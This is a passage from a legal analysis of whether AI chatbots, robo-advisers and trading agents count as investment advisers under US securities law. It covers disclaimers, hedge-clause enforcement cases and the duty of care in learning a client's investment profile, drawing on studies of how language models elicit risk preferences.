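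The same holds when the firm replaces its scoring rules with a language model. InvestmentNews' *No advisors, no problem?* (2026) describes Era, a San Francisco company that registered with the SEC to give advice through AI without client-facing human advisers. Its clients can subscribe to preset portfolio mixes and use automated services such as spending analysis.

Era also has a data hub that connects to outside AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Suppose a client connects Claude to the hub and asks whether the portfolio Era chose is too risky, and Claude recommends selling a third of it. Era is plainly responsible for the portfolio. Whether it is also responsible for Claude's opinion is open to argument, and would probably depend on how far Era presented the connection as part of its own service. Anthropic could say that it only supplied a general tool. That argument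 would be strong if Era had instead built Claude into its own app under its own name, but Era could not use it in its own defense.

### A human adviser who uses a model

A planner who pastes a client's finances into a language model and works from its draft is still the client's adviser. The planner can't pass the duty to the software company, and must answer for the recommendation as if no model had been involved. In its *AI Compliance Tips for Investment Advisers*, Morrison Foerster recommends that advisers check, before adopting a tool, whether biased results could create conflicts of interest that clients need to know about. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports Daly's view that advisers may use AI to help decide how to vote on shareholder matters, but shouldn't let models that can act on their own recommendations replace human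 judgment.

The developer's position is less certain than the planner's. The developer sells software to the planner and has no dealings with the planner's client. SEC staff have long accepted that a company selling financial data is not an adviser if the data is readily available in raw form, is not highly selective, and is not presented in a way that suggests buying or selling particular securities. Software that drafts a complete portfolio fails the last condition. Its developer more closely resembles firms that sell ready-made model portfolios to advisers. In 2022 the SEC asked for public comment on whether those firms are themselves advisers, but did not follow up with a rule.

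Daly has proposed a different use of AI, in which investors use the model directly. On February 3, 2026, he told a meeting of the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, that a fund or its adviser could offer an AI agent trained on the fund's documents. According to Simpson Thacher's *Daly Discusses the Future of E-Delivery* (2026), investors could ask the agent about fees, redemptions, benchmarks and conflicts of interest instead of reading long legal documents, which many never open. Tunstall (2026), in *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue*, lists the questions Daly expected such a tool to raise: whether it would count as marketing, whether it would have to register as an adviser, and how the SEC would supervise it. Daly called them "solvable" and invited proposals from firms, but announced no rules.

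His question about registration is hard because the answer may depend on what a shareholder asks the agent. A fund adviser's client is normally the fund, not its shareholders. If a shareholder asks what the fund charges, the agent is only explaining a document. But if it answers a question like "I'm 64 and need this money next spring, so should I stay in?", the adviser may have accidentally acquired a new client. A firm could program the agent to decline such questions, though investors are likely to ask them often. Daly had also asked in December whether the adviser, the developer or a third-party platform would be liable for bad advice. He does not speak for the SEC's commissioners, and a question in a speech is not binding.

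### A chatbot asked where to put $50,000

Suppose someone tells a general-purpose chatbot that they are 35, have no debts, hope to retire at 60 and have $50,000 in a checking account. They ask where to put the money. The chatbot suggests moving $15,000 to a savings account and investing the rest, 80% in a stock index fund and 20% in a bond fund.

The AI system's developer is a company, and what the answer says about funds is advice about securities. The percentages make that advice specific under the SEC staff's 1987 reading. If the user pays for a subscription, the developer receives compensation, since the staff do not require a separate charge for advice. The developer can fairly respond that customers pay for a tool that also writes recipes and computer code, and that none of the price is for investment advice. The developer's position is stronger when the user pays nothing, though advertising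 revenue could still count as an economic benefit.

The developer could also deny being in the business of giving such advice, but that would be easier to accept if the advice were rare. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, including their investments. If only one in a thousand of them received specific advice about securities, that would be more than 200,000 people a month.

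That leaves the publisher exclusion, but an answer tailored to one user's age, debts and plans is hard to describe as a publication in general circulation. It is more like the individual letters that the district court told Lowe to stop sending. The developer does offer one product to everyone, and nobody at the company knows the user or has a "person-to-person" relationship with them. But a robo-adviser's clients may never deal with a person either, and the SEC treats robo-advisers as advisers.

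The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle for the SEC. White's opinion in *Lowe* would allow regulation of someone who exercises judgment for a client whose circumstances they know, but only three justices, including White, took that view. In 2018, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court declined to recognize "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. It is also unsettled how far the Constitution protects a model's output.

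OpenAI's newer personal finance feature weakens several of these defenses. The company released a preview on May 15, 2026, and by June 25 had opened it to US subscribers on its Plus and Pro plans. Users can link accounts from more than 12,000 financial institutions, which gives ChatGPT access to their balances, transactions, investments and debts. ChatGPT can also store goals they mention, such as buying a car next year, as "financial memories" for later conversations. More than 50 finance professionals helped OpenAI evaluate the feature. It is difficult to call advice impersonal when it draws on a user's portfolio, or incidental when the company has built a dedicated service around it.

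Even so, much of what the feature does falls outside the Advisers Act. In OpenAI's published example, ChatGPT suggests that a user cap restaurant spending at $450 a month and automatically save $500. Neither suggestion concerns securities. If the user then asked which fund to put the $500 into and ChatGPT named one, the conversation would come within the Act's scope. The Weiss Research problem doesn't arise, because ChatGPT can't make changes to the linked accounts. OpenAI describes the feature as "not a replacement for professional financial advice", but the statutory definition depends on what a company does, so a disclaimer has limited effect.

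On a plain reading of the Act, a developer that charges for access, reads a customer's portfolio and recommends particular funds looks like an investment adviser. The case is much weaker for the developer of a free chatbot whose only information about a user is what that person has just typed. No court appears to have ruled on either case. If the SEC thinks the definition reaches too far, the Act lets it exclude, by rule or order, anyone Congress did not mean to cover. It could attach conditions to the exclusion, for instance that a chatbot must not favor products whose sellers pay its developer.

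### A broker's agent that trades for a customer

Trading agents have only recently reached ordinary investors. Robinhood, a retail brokerage, began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts less than a month before members of Congress took up the subject in June 2026, according to Miczulski in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*

If a broker builds and runs the agent itself, existing law largely determines whether the fiduciary duty applies. In a separate release on the broker exclusion, published the same day as the 2019 Interpretation, the SEC explained that a broker's advice is solely incidental when it is provided in connection with, and is reasonably related to, the broker's main business of carrying out trades. Limited discretion, such as choosing the time of day to fill a customer's order, can qualify, but unlimited discretion over what to buy and sell cannot. An agent that suggests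 a trade and waits for approval could therefore leave the broker inside the exclusion and subject to Regulation Best Interest. One with a standing instruction to "invest the rest" would probably make the broker an adviser. Charging a separate monthly fee for the agent's advice would also disqualify the broker from the exclusion, because the fee would be special compensation.

The law is much less clear when the customer connects an agent from another company. The broker can argue that it only carries out orders, and the developer can argue that it only supplies software, which the customer chose to connect and told what to do. Each argument is reasonable on its own, but if both succeed, nobody owes the customer a fiduciary duty for the agent's decisions, even though a human portfolio manager making the same decisions would owe one.

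Weiss Research is the closest precedent for treating the developer as an adviser. In that case, too, one company chose the trades while another held the account, and the SEC held the company that chose the trades responsible. But Weiss Research's staff wrote the recommendations and knew that brokers would act on them. A model's developer may not know that a particular customer is using it to trade, and the customer's instruction may leave the model little to decide. "Buy ten shares if the price falls below $40" is an order, and software that carries it out exercises no judgment. With "keep a year of expenses in cash and invest the rest", nearly all the judgment comes from the model. The developer's argument that it only makes a tool therefore gets weaker as the instruction gets vaguer, and weaker still if the developer markets its model for investing.

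The developer might also have to register as a broker. Federal law defines a broker as someone in the business of "effecting securities transactions for the account of others", and Debevoise warns that this could include the developer or operator of an agent designed to help people place trades. Whether it does would depend on how much of the process the tool handles. A broker would have other obligations, but not the fiduciary duty of the Advisers Act.

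### Congress asks, and the SEC waits

House Democrats raised these issues with SEC chairman Paul Atkins in a letter dated June 23, 2026 (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Foster and Sherman, who led the group, are the senior Democrats on the House subcommittees for financial institutions and capital markets. The letter has seven signatures, but *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) lists an eighth signer, Brittany Pettersen.

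The members were troubled by the disclaimers that came with the new services. Brokers had told customers that they might not guarantee the accuracy or suitability of an agent's output, and that they did not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. Foster and Sherman observed that AI developers had "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework". They asked 13 questions, including when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether the people who provide or control an agent must act in the user's best interest. They also asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest. Their last question was whether the SEC has enough authority to deal with the risks or needs new legislation.

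They requested answers by July 31. Two weeks after that date, the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public response, and none seems to have appeared since. The post notes that a letter from members of the minority party has no legal force, and that agencies often answer such letters late, privately or never. The silence is therefore weak evidence of the SEC's views.

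In May, before the letter, Atkins told a technology conference that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). This covers the robo-adviser, the planner who uses a model and the broker that runs its own agent. It doesn't help with an agent that the customer connected, because, as elmerdata.ai notes, it is unclear who deployed it. The broker allowed access, the developer supplied the model and the customer connected them.

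SEC staff addressed a similar problem in April 2026 with a statement on when the provider of certain user interfaces has to register as a broker. Atkins cited the statement in the same speech as a starting point for possible rules on blockchain-based markets. Staff could publish a similar statement for trading agents, explaining how much discretion turns a toolmaker into an adviser. A developer could also ask for a no-action letter, in which staff say that they would not recommend enforcement on a given set of facts. Daly has invited such requests, but a developer that believes the Advisers Act doesn't cover it has little reason to ask, because staff might disagree.

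## What a contract or disclaimer can and cannot change

The terms of use for AI services usually warn customers not to rely on the answers, though few customers read them. If the provider is an investment adviser, its terms can define the work it takes on, but they can't waive its fiduciary duty in doing that work.

### Scope and waiver

The SEC's 2019 Interpretation lets an adviser and a client shape their relationship by agreement, as long as the adviser discloses the terms fully and fairly and the client gives informed consent. The adviser's specific obligations depend on what it has agreed to do. If a client hires an adviser only to choose funds for her retirement account, the adviser doesn't have to review her life insurance. But it must choose the funds carefully and loyally, whatever the contract says.

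The SEC's 2018 draft was blunter. It said that an adviser could not "disclose or negotiate away" the duty and that an investor could not waive it. A committee of the American Bar Association objected that this cast doubt on whether the parties could define the adviser's services at all. The SEC narrowed the sentence to general waivers and gave three examples, which it considers inconsistent with the Advisers Act however sophisticated the client is:

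- a statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary
- a blanket waiver of all conflicts of interest
- a waiver of any specific obligation under the Act

The legal basis is section 215(a), which voids any provision "binding any person to waive compliance with any provision of this title". Congress had such clauses in mind from the start. The original bill's declaration of policy included a complaint about advisers who could "relieve themselves of their fiduciary obligations".

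The SEC also quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* to explain why the law treats a general release differently from consent to something specific. A client who agrees that the adviser may buy its own firm's bond fund, at a stated fee of 0.4% a year, can judge what she is accepting, but a client who waives "all conflicts" can't foresee how the adviser might use the waiver. If the adviser is a language model that the firm replaces every few months, the firm may not be able to foresee how the waiver will be used either.

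The ban on waiving specific obligations is harder to reconcile with the freedom to set the scope of the service. Monitoring is part of the duty of care, yet the SEC allows the parties to agree on quarterly checks. The best explanation is that the job determines how much monitoring the duty requires, while some other obligations apply to every advisory contract. For example, section 205(a)(2) requires a registered adviser's contract to prohibit the adviser from assigning it without the client's consent. The SEC penalized two firms for reserving the right to assign contracts "without notice and without Client's consent" (*In the Matter of FamilyWealth Advisers, LLC and FamilyWealth Asset Management, LLC*, 2026).

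For less obvious clauses, it helps to ask whether the clause describes work the adviser won't do or excuses the adviser for doing its work badly.

### Hedge clauses

A hedge clause purports to limit the adviser's liability. It usually states that the firm won't pay for certain breaches, without mentioning the fiduciary duty.

SEC officials have given opinions on hedge clauses since 1951, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Prunes Use of Hedge Clauses*. In 1974 the staff drafted a sample of acceptable wording. In a 2007 letter, the staff said that whether a clause was acceptable depended on the circumstances. Some commenters told the SEC in 2018 that the letter had made it easier for private fund advisers to disclaim their duties under state law. The SEC thought this was a misreading and withdrew the letter in 2019.

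Whether an adviser may use a clause that purports to excuse conduct for which the client has a claim that cannot be waived still depends on the circumstances when the client is an institution. With retail clients, the SEC sees "few (if any) circumstances" in which an adviser may use one. Such a clause may be void, but a client who believes it may never call a lawyer, even after signing a release of "all claims" and then losing $20,000 to careless advice. The SEC therefore treats the clause as a misleading statement under section 206(2), and it doesn't have to show that the firm tried to enforce it.

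The SEC's *In the Matter of Comprehensive Capital Management, Inc.* (2022) shows how little room advisers have to limit their liability by contract. The New Jersey firm managed about $63 million, mostly or entirely for retail clients. Its contract required clients to hold it "forever harmless from all claims" arising from the acts of a long list of people. A savings clause added that nothing in the contract waived the client's rights under federal securities law. SEC examiners noticed the hold-harmless clause in 2018. In May 2019 the firm assured them that it would not enforce the clause, but it didn't tell its clients.

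Weeks later the firm began using a new version, which limited its liability to its own "acts of gross negligence or willful misconduct" and again included a savings clause. The SEC found that this misstated the law, because an adviser can violate section 206(2) through ordinary negligence. It also found no evidence that retail clients would understand the original savings clause, since the firm had no procedure for assessing their legal knowledge or explaining the wording to them. The firm stated in its compliance manual that its contracts contained no hedge clauses.

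In the SEC's *In the Matter of ClearPath Capital Partners, LLC* (2024), the wording was milder. One of ClearPath's contracts excused good-faith conduct unless it amounted to gross negligence, willful misconduct "or a breach of applicable law". Read literally, this excuses almost nothing, because a negligent breach of fiduciary duty is a breach of applicable law. But a client who didn't know that wouldn't see that the exception covers ordinary carelessness. The SEC judged the clause by how a retail client would probably understand it and found that it could mislead. ClearPath also advised private funds, and one fund's agreement was much blunter. Investors waived all present and future claims for breaches of fiduciary duty that would conflict with the agreement, and promised to reimburse the firm if anyone brought such a claim on their behalf.

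Neither case shows how much a firm would pay for a hedge clause alone. The SEC (2022) announced that Comprehensive Capital Management had agreed to pay more than $375,000, but the firm had also overcharged clients, and this was the third action against it since 2013. ClearPath's $65,000 penalty also covered late financial statements for its funds.

The SEC has kept the policy under new leadership. Akin Gump's *Hedge Clauses in Focus* (2026) points out that the FamilyWealth case, with penalties totaling $150,000, came when the SEC was bringing few enforcement actions under Chairman Atkins. The FamilyWealth firms' contracts even required clients to cover losses the firms incurred by violating securities law.

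The National Law Review's *SEC Renewed Action on Hedge Clauses* notes that not everyone accepts the SEC's position, although many advisers cut back their clauses in response. One difficulty with that position is that, under *Transamerica*, clients can't sue for damages under section 206. Their damages claims come mostly from state law, and many states let people contract out of liability for ordinary negligence. A contract that limits the firm's liability to gross negligence may therefore give a client a fairly accurate picture of what she could recover. The SEC could answer that she can still sue to cancel the contract, and that some state claims can't be waived. Both firms and FamilyWealth settled, so no court had to decide.

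Stradley Ronon also notes that the Investment Company Act lets a mutual fund's adviser limit its liability for ordinary negligence, even though retail investors own many of these funds. This makes it harder to argue that any limit on negligence claims is inherently deceptive. It is still reasonable to treat funds and individuals differently, because a fund has a board to negotiate for it and a person clicking "I agree" does not.

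### Five clauses in an AI adviser's terms

Suppose a registered firm charges $10 a month for a chatbot that recommends funds and trades in one linked account. A 58-year-old client with $22,000 of credit card debt links a retirement account holding $80,000. The firm's terms of service contain five clauses that are common in some form.

The disclaimer "Nothing in this service is financial advice" is false when the firm sells recommendations. It also comes close to the forbidden statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary, and a client who believed it might think she had no rights. A narrower disclaimer can work. Global Predictions, a registered firm that gives advice through an app called PortfolioPilot, states in its terms that it advises only people who have signed a client agreement, and that its public web pages are educational and impersonal. That description is fair, but it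 would stop being accurate if a free chatbot on one of those pages asked for a visitor's age and savings and then named a fund.

A contract can limit a firm's advice to the account a client has linked, but it doesn't let the firm ignore the rest of the client's finances. The SEC allows a pension fund's bond manager to consider only the fund's objectives for its bonds. For a retail client, it expects a reasonable inquiry into the client's whole financial situation. If a client has credit card debt, the firm doesn't have to manage it, but it should know about the debt before putting her money into stocks that she may have to sell to pay it.

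The limit also works only if the chatbot stays within it. A human adviser who has read the contract can decline to discuss a client's other accounts, but a language model will tend to answer whatever the client asks unless its developer prevents it. If the chatbot tells her to sell a fund she holds elsewhere, the firm will struggle to argue that it gave no advice on that account.

It is doubtful that the clause "We do not monitor your investments after the chat ends" would hold here, because the client pays every month and the software trades for her. The clause would be fine if the firm sold a single plan for a one-time fee, though the firm would probably have no duty to monitor in that case even without it. In the SEC's examples of acceptable limits, an adviser in a continuing relationship still monitors the account, with monthly or quarterly checks and, if the parties agree, attention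 to market events in between.

A clause that excludes monitoring would also restrict what the chatbot can recommend. Leveraged funds, which multiply an index's daily gains and losses, are rarely right for a retail client, and the SEC expects an adviser who recommends one to monitor it daily. A firm with such a clause would have to keep its chatbot from recommending these funds.

A warning that "outputs may be wrong" is true, and Form ADV already requires firms to explain the material risks of their methods. But the warning doesn't lower the standard of care, and the firm still needs a reasonable basis for each recommendation. The warning can also mislead if the firm knows more than it discloses. If the firm's tests showed that the chatbot misstated the tax on early withdrawals in 6% of conversations, saying only that outputs "may" be wrong would hide something the client would want to know.

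Vague warnings of this kind seem to be common. Green (2026), in *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV more often than they admit*, describes a study of 388 adviser brochures, of which 27.6% mentioned AI risk but only 23.7% disclosed any use of AI. At least 15 brochures therefore mentioned AI risk without disclosing that the firm used AI, though some of those firms may have meant the risk from other companies' systems.

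An advisory firm should delete a clause such as "You release us from all claims." Global Predictions used a similar clause in an earlier contract. Stradley Ronon quotes the SEC's finding that it purported to free the company from "any claim or demand" on any legal theory. The SEC (2024) listed the clause among several violations, most of them false advertising, for which Global Predictions paid $175,000.

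Adding "to the extent the law allows" would not fix the release, because retail clients don't know what the law allows. A chatbot could in principle explain the clause to each client in plain words and check that she understood it, which Comprehensive Capital Management never did. But to explain it honestly, the chatbot would have to tell her that she can still bring the claims that matter most, which would defeat the purpose of the clause.

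It is less clear what a firm could safely write instead. Akin Gump observes that the SEC did not explain in the FamilyWealth case what wording would have been acceptable. Katten's *Are Hedge Clauses Valid* (2025) offers the rule of thumb that a clause is less likely to be valid the more general it is and the less sophisticated the client.

### When the disclaimer and the conduct disagree

A harder case is a company that never registered as an adviser. Its chatbot begins each answer with "I'm not a financial adviser," then tells a user to sell a third of her stock fund and buy a particular bond fund.

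Section 215(a) voids waivers of the Advisers Act, but it can't by itself settle whether the Act covers a company that says it isn't an adviser, because a company that isn't one has no duties under the Act to waive. That depends on whether the company's conduct meets the statutory definition. A disclaimer doesn't take a company outside the definition, since any adviser could then avoid the Act by printing one, although claiming to be an adviser can help bring a company within it.

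There is a case for giving disclaimers more weight, but it better supports having the SEC use its power to exclude some services from the definition of investment adviser, on conditions that protect users, than letting each company exempt itself with a disclaimer. An adult who pays $20 a month for a general-purpose tool and has read a clear warning may know exactly what she is getting. If warnings counted for nothing, developers might block questions about investing altogether, and people who can't afford an adviser would lose the most.

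A disclaimer can still be evidence of what the company offered and what the user expected. It is persuasive when the product's behavior matches it, for instance when a chatbot explains how bond funds work but declines to say whether a particular user should buy one.

In its disclaimer, OpenAI states that ChatGPT is no replacement for professional advice but doesn't deny that ChatGPT gives advice. On the same page, OpenAI promotes its personal finance feature as making ChatGPT's guidance "more personal and complete". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* argues that the disclaimer accompanies a product designed to feel like professional advice, and that the risk comes from the difference between how the product looks and what it legally is.

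The Next Web also states that ChatGPT has no legal obligation to act in a client's best interest. That is true of the program, but whether OpenAI has such an obligation is unsettled, and the disclaimer is unlikely to decide it. Other developers face the same question, including Perplexity, an AI search company that began letting users connect their brokerage accounts a day before OpenAI did.

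## The duty of care: understanding the client

An adviser can't serve a client's objectives without knowing them, so the SEC expects advisers to form a reasonable understanding of those objectives before recommending anything.

### The investment profile

An adviser to a retail client must make a reasonable inquiry into at least the client's financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and financial goals, which the SEC together calls the client's investment profile. How much the adviser must find out depends on who the client is, what the adviser has agreed to do and how complex the advice will be. An adviser who writes a comprehensive financial plan would generally need to know the client's income, investments, other assets, debts, marital status, tax status, insurance and goals. One who only helps a client choose a fund in a workplace retirement account could presumably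 ask less.

The four items don't include tolerance for risk. The adviser considers that at the next step, when it assesses whether its clients "can and are willing to tolerate the risks" of an investment. A client's ability to bear a loss depends on her savings, her income and when she needs the money, but it is for her to say whether she is willing to bear it.

In a continuing relationship, the adviser generally has to keep the client's profile up to date. The SEC's 2018 draft required this without qualification, but the final version requires only updates that are reasonable in the circumstances, and none for one-time advice. If the client retires, marries or divorces, or if a relevant tax law changes, the adviser may have to ask again.

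The duty of care depends heavily on what the adviser knows. A human planner may not hear about a client's retirement until their next meeting, but a firm with access to her bank account could see within a month that her salary had stopped. The firm's argument that nobody looked would be weak if its software was reading the same account to decide how much she could invest.

An adviser who has made a reasonable inquiry can generally rely on what the client says about her financial circumstances. If she misled the adviser, the SEC doesn't think the adviser should be held responsible for the result. But a firm that never asked about debts can't blame the client for not disclosing them. The SEC was also writing about financial facts, such as how much a client has in savings. It is less clear that an adviser may take a client's word that she is an aggressive investor.

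### Questionnaires and the 2017 guidance

On February 23, 2017, the SEC published staff guidance on how robo-advisers could meet their obligations (SEC, 2017; reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives*, 2017). Staff had noticed that some firms built a portfolio from a client's age, income and goals alone, while others also asked about living expenses, risk tolerance or when the client would need the money. Some questionnaires did not let clients explain their answers, and often nobody at the firm could ask a follow-up question.

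SEC staff suggested that firms first consider whether their questions elicit enough information to support both the initial recommendation and later advice. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021) reports that SEC examiners found some firms "relied on just a few data points". According to InvestmentNews' *SEC warns of widespread issues with robo-advice*, a typical questionnaire has about a dozen questions and takes 15 minutes. That could be enough for a simple service if the questions are well chosen, but asking several questions about how a client feels when markets fall won't show whether she has any savings.

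Questions must also be clear. "When will you need this money?" might refer to the first withdrawal or the last, which for a retiree could be 25 years apart. Staff suggested adding on-screen explanations or examples.

Staff were also concerned about conflicting answers, such as those of a client who wants a conservative strategy but would like to invest mainly in high-yield bonds, which pay more because the borrower is more likely to default. Another example was an elderly client who reports a long investment horizon. That client may not have made a mistake, since an 80-year-old can sensibly invest for her grandchildren. An apparent conflict is a reason for the firm to ask the client about the answers, and it shouldn't simply correct them.

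When a client's answers conflict, the guidance suggests that the software either alert her and invite her to reconsider, or flag the answers for the firm to review. An alert costs the firm almost nothing, but a client in a hurry may change an answer just to clear it. An employee is more likely to find out why the answers conflict, but the review uses staff time that robo-advisers were designed to save.

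Many robo-advisers also let clients override the recommendation, for example by moving a slider toward a riskier portfolio. SEC staff suggested that firms explain why another portfolio might suit the client better, but did not suggest that they block the client's choice.

The guidance is not binding. It gives the views of one SEC division, and the Commission neither approved nor disapproved it. Most of its suggestions are things a firm "may wish to consider". Still, the SEC cited it in its 2019 Interpretation, and in a negligence case under section 206(2), the guidance could be evidence of what a careful firm would have considered.

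### What a conversation adds

A language model can ask follow-up questions when a client's answers conflict, explain terms she doesn't know and learn from her reactions. *PreFER* (2026) proposes a robo-adviser that recommends an investment, asks how well it matches the client's preferences, revises its estimate of her risk tolerance and tries again until she is satisfied. This may suit people who can't describe their risk tolerance but recognize a portfolio they dislike. It wouldn't show whether a client can afford the losses that a portfolio she likes might bring.

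A firm can use account data to check what a client says, for example by comparing her statement that she has no debts with her credit card balance. But the data cover only the accounts she has linked, and they show her past spending, not her plans. The staff guidance also warns firms not to imply that they consider information they don't use. A chatbot that links to a client's mortgage account but ignores the mortgage when it recommends funds would raise that problem.

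The drawback of a conversation is that it has no fixed end. A chatbot may start recommending funds after asking two questions, whereas a client has to answer every required question to complete a questionnaire.

### Experiments on eliciting preferences

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues recruited 64 people at a university and got usable data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short narrative, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. Each narrative implied three investment preferences. A chatbot built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, interviewed the participant, typically for about five minutes, and the researchers checked how many of the preferences it identified. For comparison, a human financial expert interviewed three participants for each type of investor.

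The expert identified 85% of the investors' preferences and the chatbot 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. They tied on an investor who wanted fast-growing healthcare companies, and the chatbot was only slightly behind on a cautious investor. The third investor took risks and looked for underpriced stocks in industries that rise and fall with the economy. For this investor, the chatbot scored 53% and the expert 89%.

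Some of these errors arose because participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, which look cheap relative to what the company earns or owns. Others came from the model, which sometimes recorded preferences participants had never expressed, especially when their answers were hesitant or contradictory. That is when a client most needs an adviser to take time to ask questions.

Participants then discussed four stocks with a chatbot and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse). The average correlation was 0.11 when the chatbot had no information about the investor and 0.31 when it had the interview results. When it had the results, the average was 0.48 if the interview had captured more than half the preferences and −0.23 if it had not.

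Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a chatbot with a wrong profile steers people toward unsuitable stocks. This is plausible, but a participant who misread the narrative would probably have given both a poor interview and a poor ranking, whatever the chatbot said. Some of the negative correlation may therefore be due to participants' confusion rather than bad advice.

The participants could barely tell the chatbots apart. They rated how well the adviser understood their needs on a seven-point scale, giving 5.76 to the chatbot that knew nothing about them and 5.72 to the one that did. In a second comparison, participants were more willing to reuse a cheerful, extroverted chatbot than a careful one, even though their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to it. A firm therefore can't use client satisfaction as evidence that it took care, or count on clients to notice its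 mistakes.

The model was much weaker than current ones. The interviews covered tastes in stocks but not debts, savings or dates, which make up much of an investment profile.

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They used records of real US households that had answered the same question about their willingness to take financial risk in 2007 and 2009. In that survey, 41% of households changed their answer. The researchers gave each model the facts about 800 households twice, changing only the risk answer, and asked what share of each household's savings should be in stocks.

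For households whose answer had changed, the recommended stock share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On $90,000, a 30-point change moves $27,000 into or out of stocks. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommended share by no more than 4.2 points on average. Some households had good reason to change their minds between 2007 and 2009, but answers that other people gave six months apart, with no financial crisis in between, produced similar swings. Telling the models to act in the client's best interest made little difference.

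Asking the client one question about a changed answer helped far more. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the client's latest answer differed by one level from her previous one. When the models gave advice immediately, the stock share moved by 33.5 points. It moved by only 1.9 points when the adviser first asked about the change and the client said she had picked the wrong statement. If she said she meant the change, the models followed it.

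Warning the models that risk answers are unreliable worked less well, because it also halved their response to changes that clients had confirmed. In the main test, the warning raised the average stock share for people who had refused all financial risk from 4% to 22%. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this helps a client who answered by mistake but overrides one who meant it. Asking lets a client correct a mistake or confirm her choice. Their test cost about a fifth of a cent per request, so a firm would struggle to argue that asking was too expensive.

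The researchers supplied the question, though, and the client's scripted reply was clear. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can choose their own questions. They withheld facts from problems in logic, mathematics, biology and medicine, and let models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash ask for what they needed. The models almost always noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped asking too soon. They answered the logic problems correctly when given all the facts, so their weakness was in asking for missing information.

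None of those problems involved financial advice, and newer models may do better. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed an essential premise from finance exam questions and found a similar pattern: general-purpose models tended to guess. The models' scores are hard to interpret, however, because several did better on the incomplete questions than on the complete ones.

A firm can decide for itself when the chatbot has enough information, by preventing it from recommending anything until it has an answer on each part of the investment profile. The model can still choose the wording and the follow-up questions. This combines the completeness of a questionnaire with the flexibility of a conversation. Huang and colleagues found that a poor first question did little harm if a model kept looking for the right information, which is another reason for the firm to control when the model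 stops asking questions.

When an AI adviser works only from a client's request, its advice depends on what the client thinks to mention. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 US adults write requests for advice, then simulated people following GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. Average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher when the requests came from people with high financial literacy rather than low. The SEC's standard makes the adviser responsible for finding out about the client, so a client shouldn't get worse advice because she didn't know which facts mattered.

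Human advisers don't always tailor their advice either. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites Canadian evidence that advisers' own characteristics explained more of the variation in client portfolios than clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did.

### A client of 62 who calls herself aggressive

Suppose a 62-year-old wants to invest $90,000. She has another $16,000 in savings, enough to cover four months of spending. She calls herself an aggressive investor and says she needs the money in two years.

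These facts could describe two very different people. One plans to stop working at 64 and live on the $90,000 until she claims Social Security at 67. If she put it all in stocks and they fell 30%, she would lose $27,000, or nearly seven months of spending. The other will have a pension at 64 that covers all her bills, and wants to start taking $300 a month from the account for travel. She could leave most of the money invested for decades.

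The SEC doesn't prescribe a list of questions, but a reasonable inquiry before any recommendation would have to distinguish between these two clients. It would include at least the following:

- What is the money for, how much of it will you need in two years, and could you wait longer?
- Are you working now, and what income will you have when you stop?
- What else do you own, and what do you owe?
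- Are you married, and does anyone depend on you financially?
- Is the money in a retirement account, and would you owe tax if you sold what you hold now?
- What have you invested in before, and what did you do when it lost value?
- What do you mean by "aggressive"?

A questionnaire could fail by averaging her answers. Suppose it scores her 9 out of 10 for willingness to take risk, 1 for her two-year horizon and 2 for her savings. The average is 4, which might put her in a "moderate" portfolio with half the money in stocks. That is probably too risky for the first client and may be too cautious for the second. If the software instead warns her that "aggressive" and "two years" conflict, she might make the form consistent but wrong by changing two years to ten, because she has always thought of herself as an aggressive investor.

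A conversation could fail because the chatbot asks about the wrong thing. The client mentions how well her technology shares have done, and the chatbot asks whether she is comfortable with ups and downs. She says yes, and it recommends a stock fund without asking what happens in two years. A clarifying question like the one Bakshi and colleagues tested wouldn't help, because she would sincerely confirm that she is an aggressive investor and the chatbot still wouldn't know whether she can afford the risk. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that models already focus almost entirely on willingness to take risk when they set a portfolio.

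The chatbot could also ask every question on the list and still lose an answer. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, a second step condensed each interview into a short profile for the chatbot to use. If such a profile recorded "aggressive, wants growth" but left out the two years, the later advice would not reflect what she had said. The firm could reduce this risk by showing her the profile and asking her to correct it before the chatbot recommends anything.

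If a firm's chatbot asks a client about her debts and she says she has none when she owes $30,000, the SEC's position on relying on clients' answers should protect the firm. It would protect the firm much less if the firm had linked her credit card account and could see the balance.

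## The duty of care: a reasonable basis for the advice

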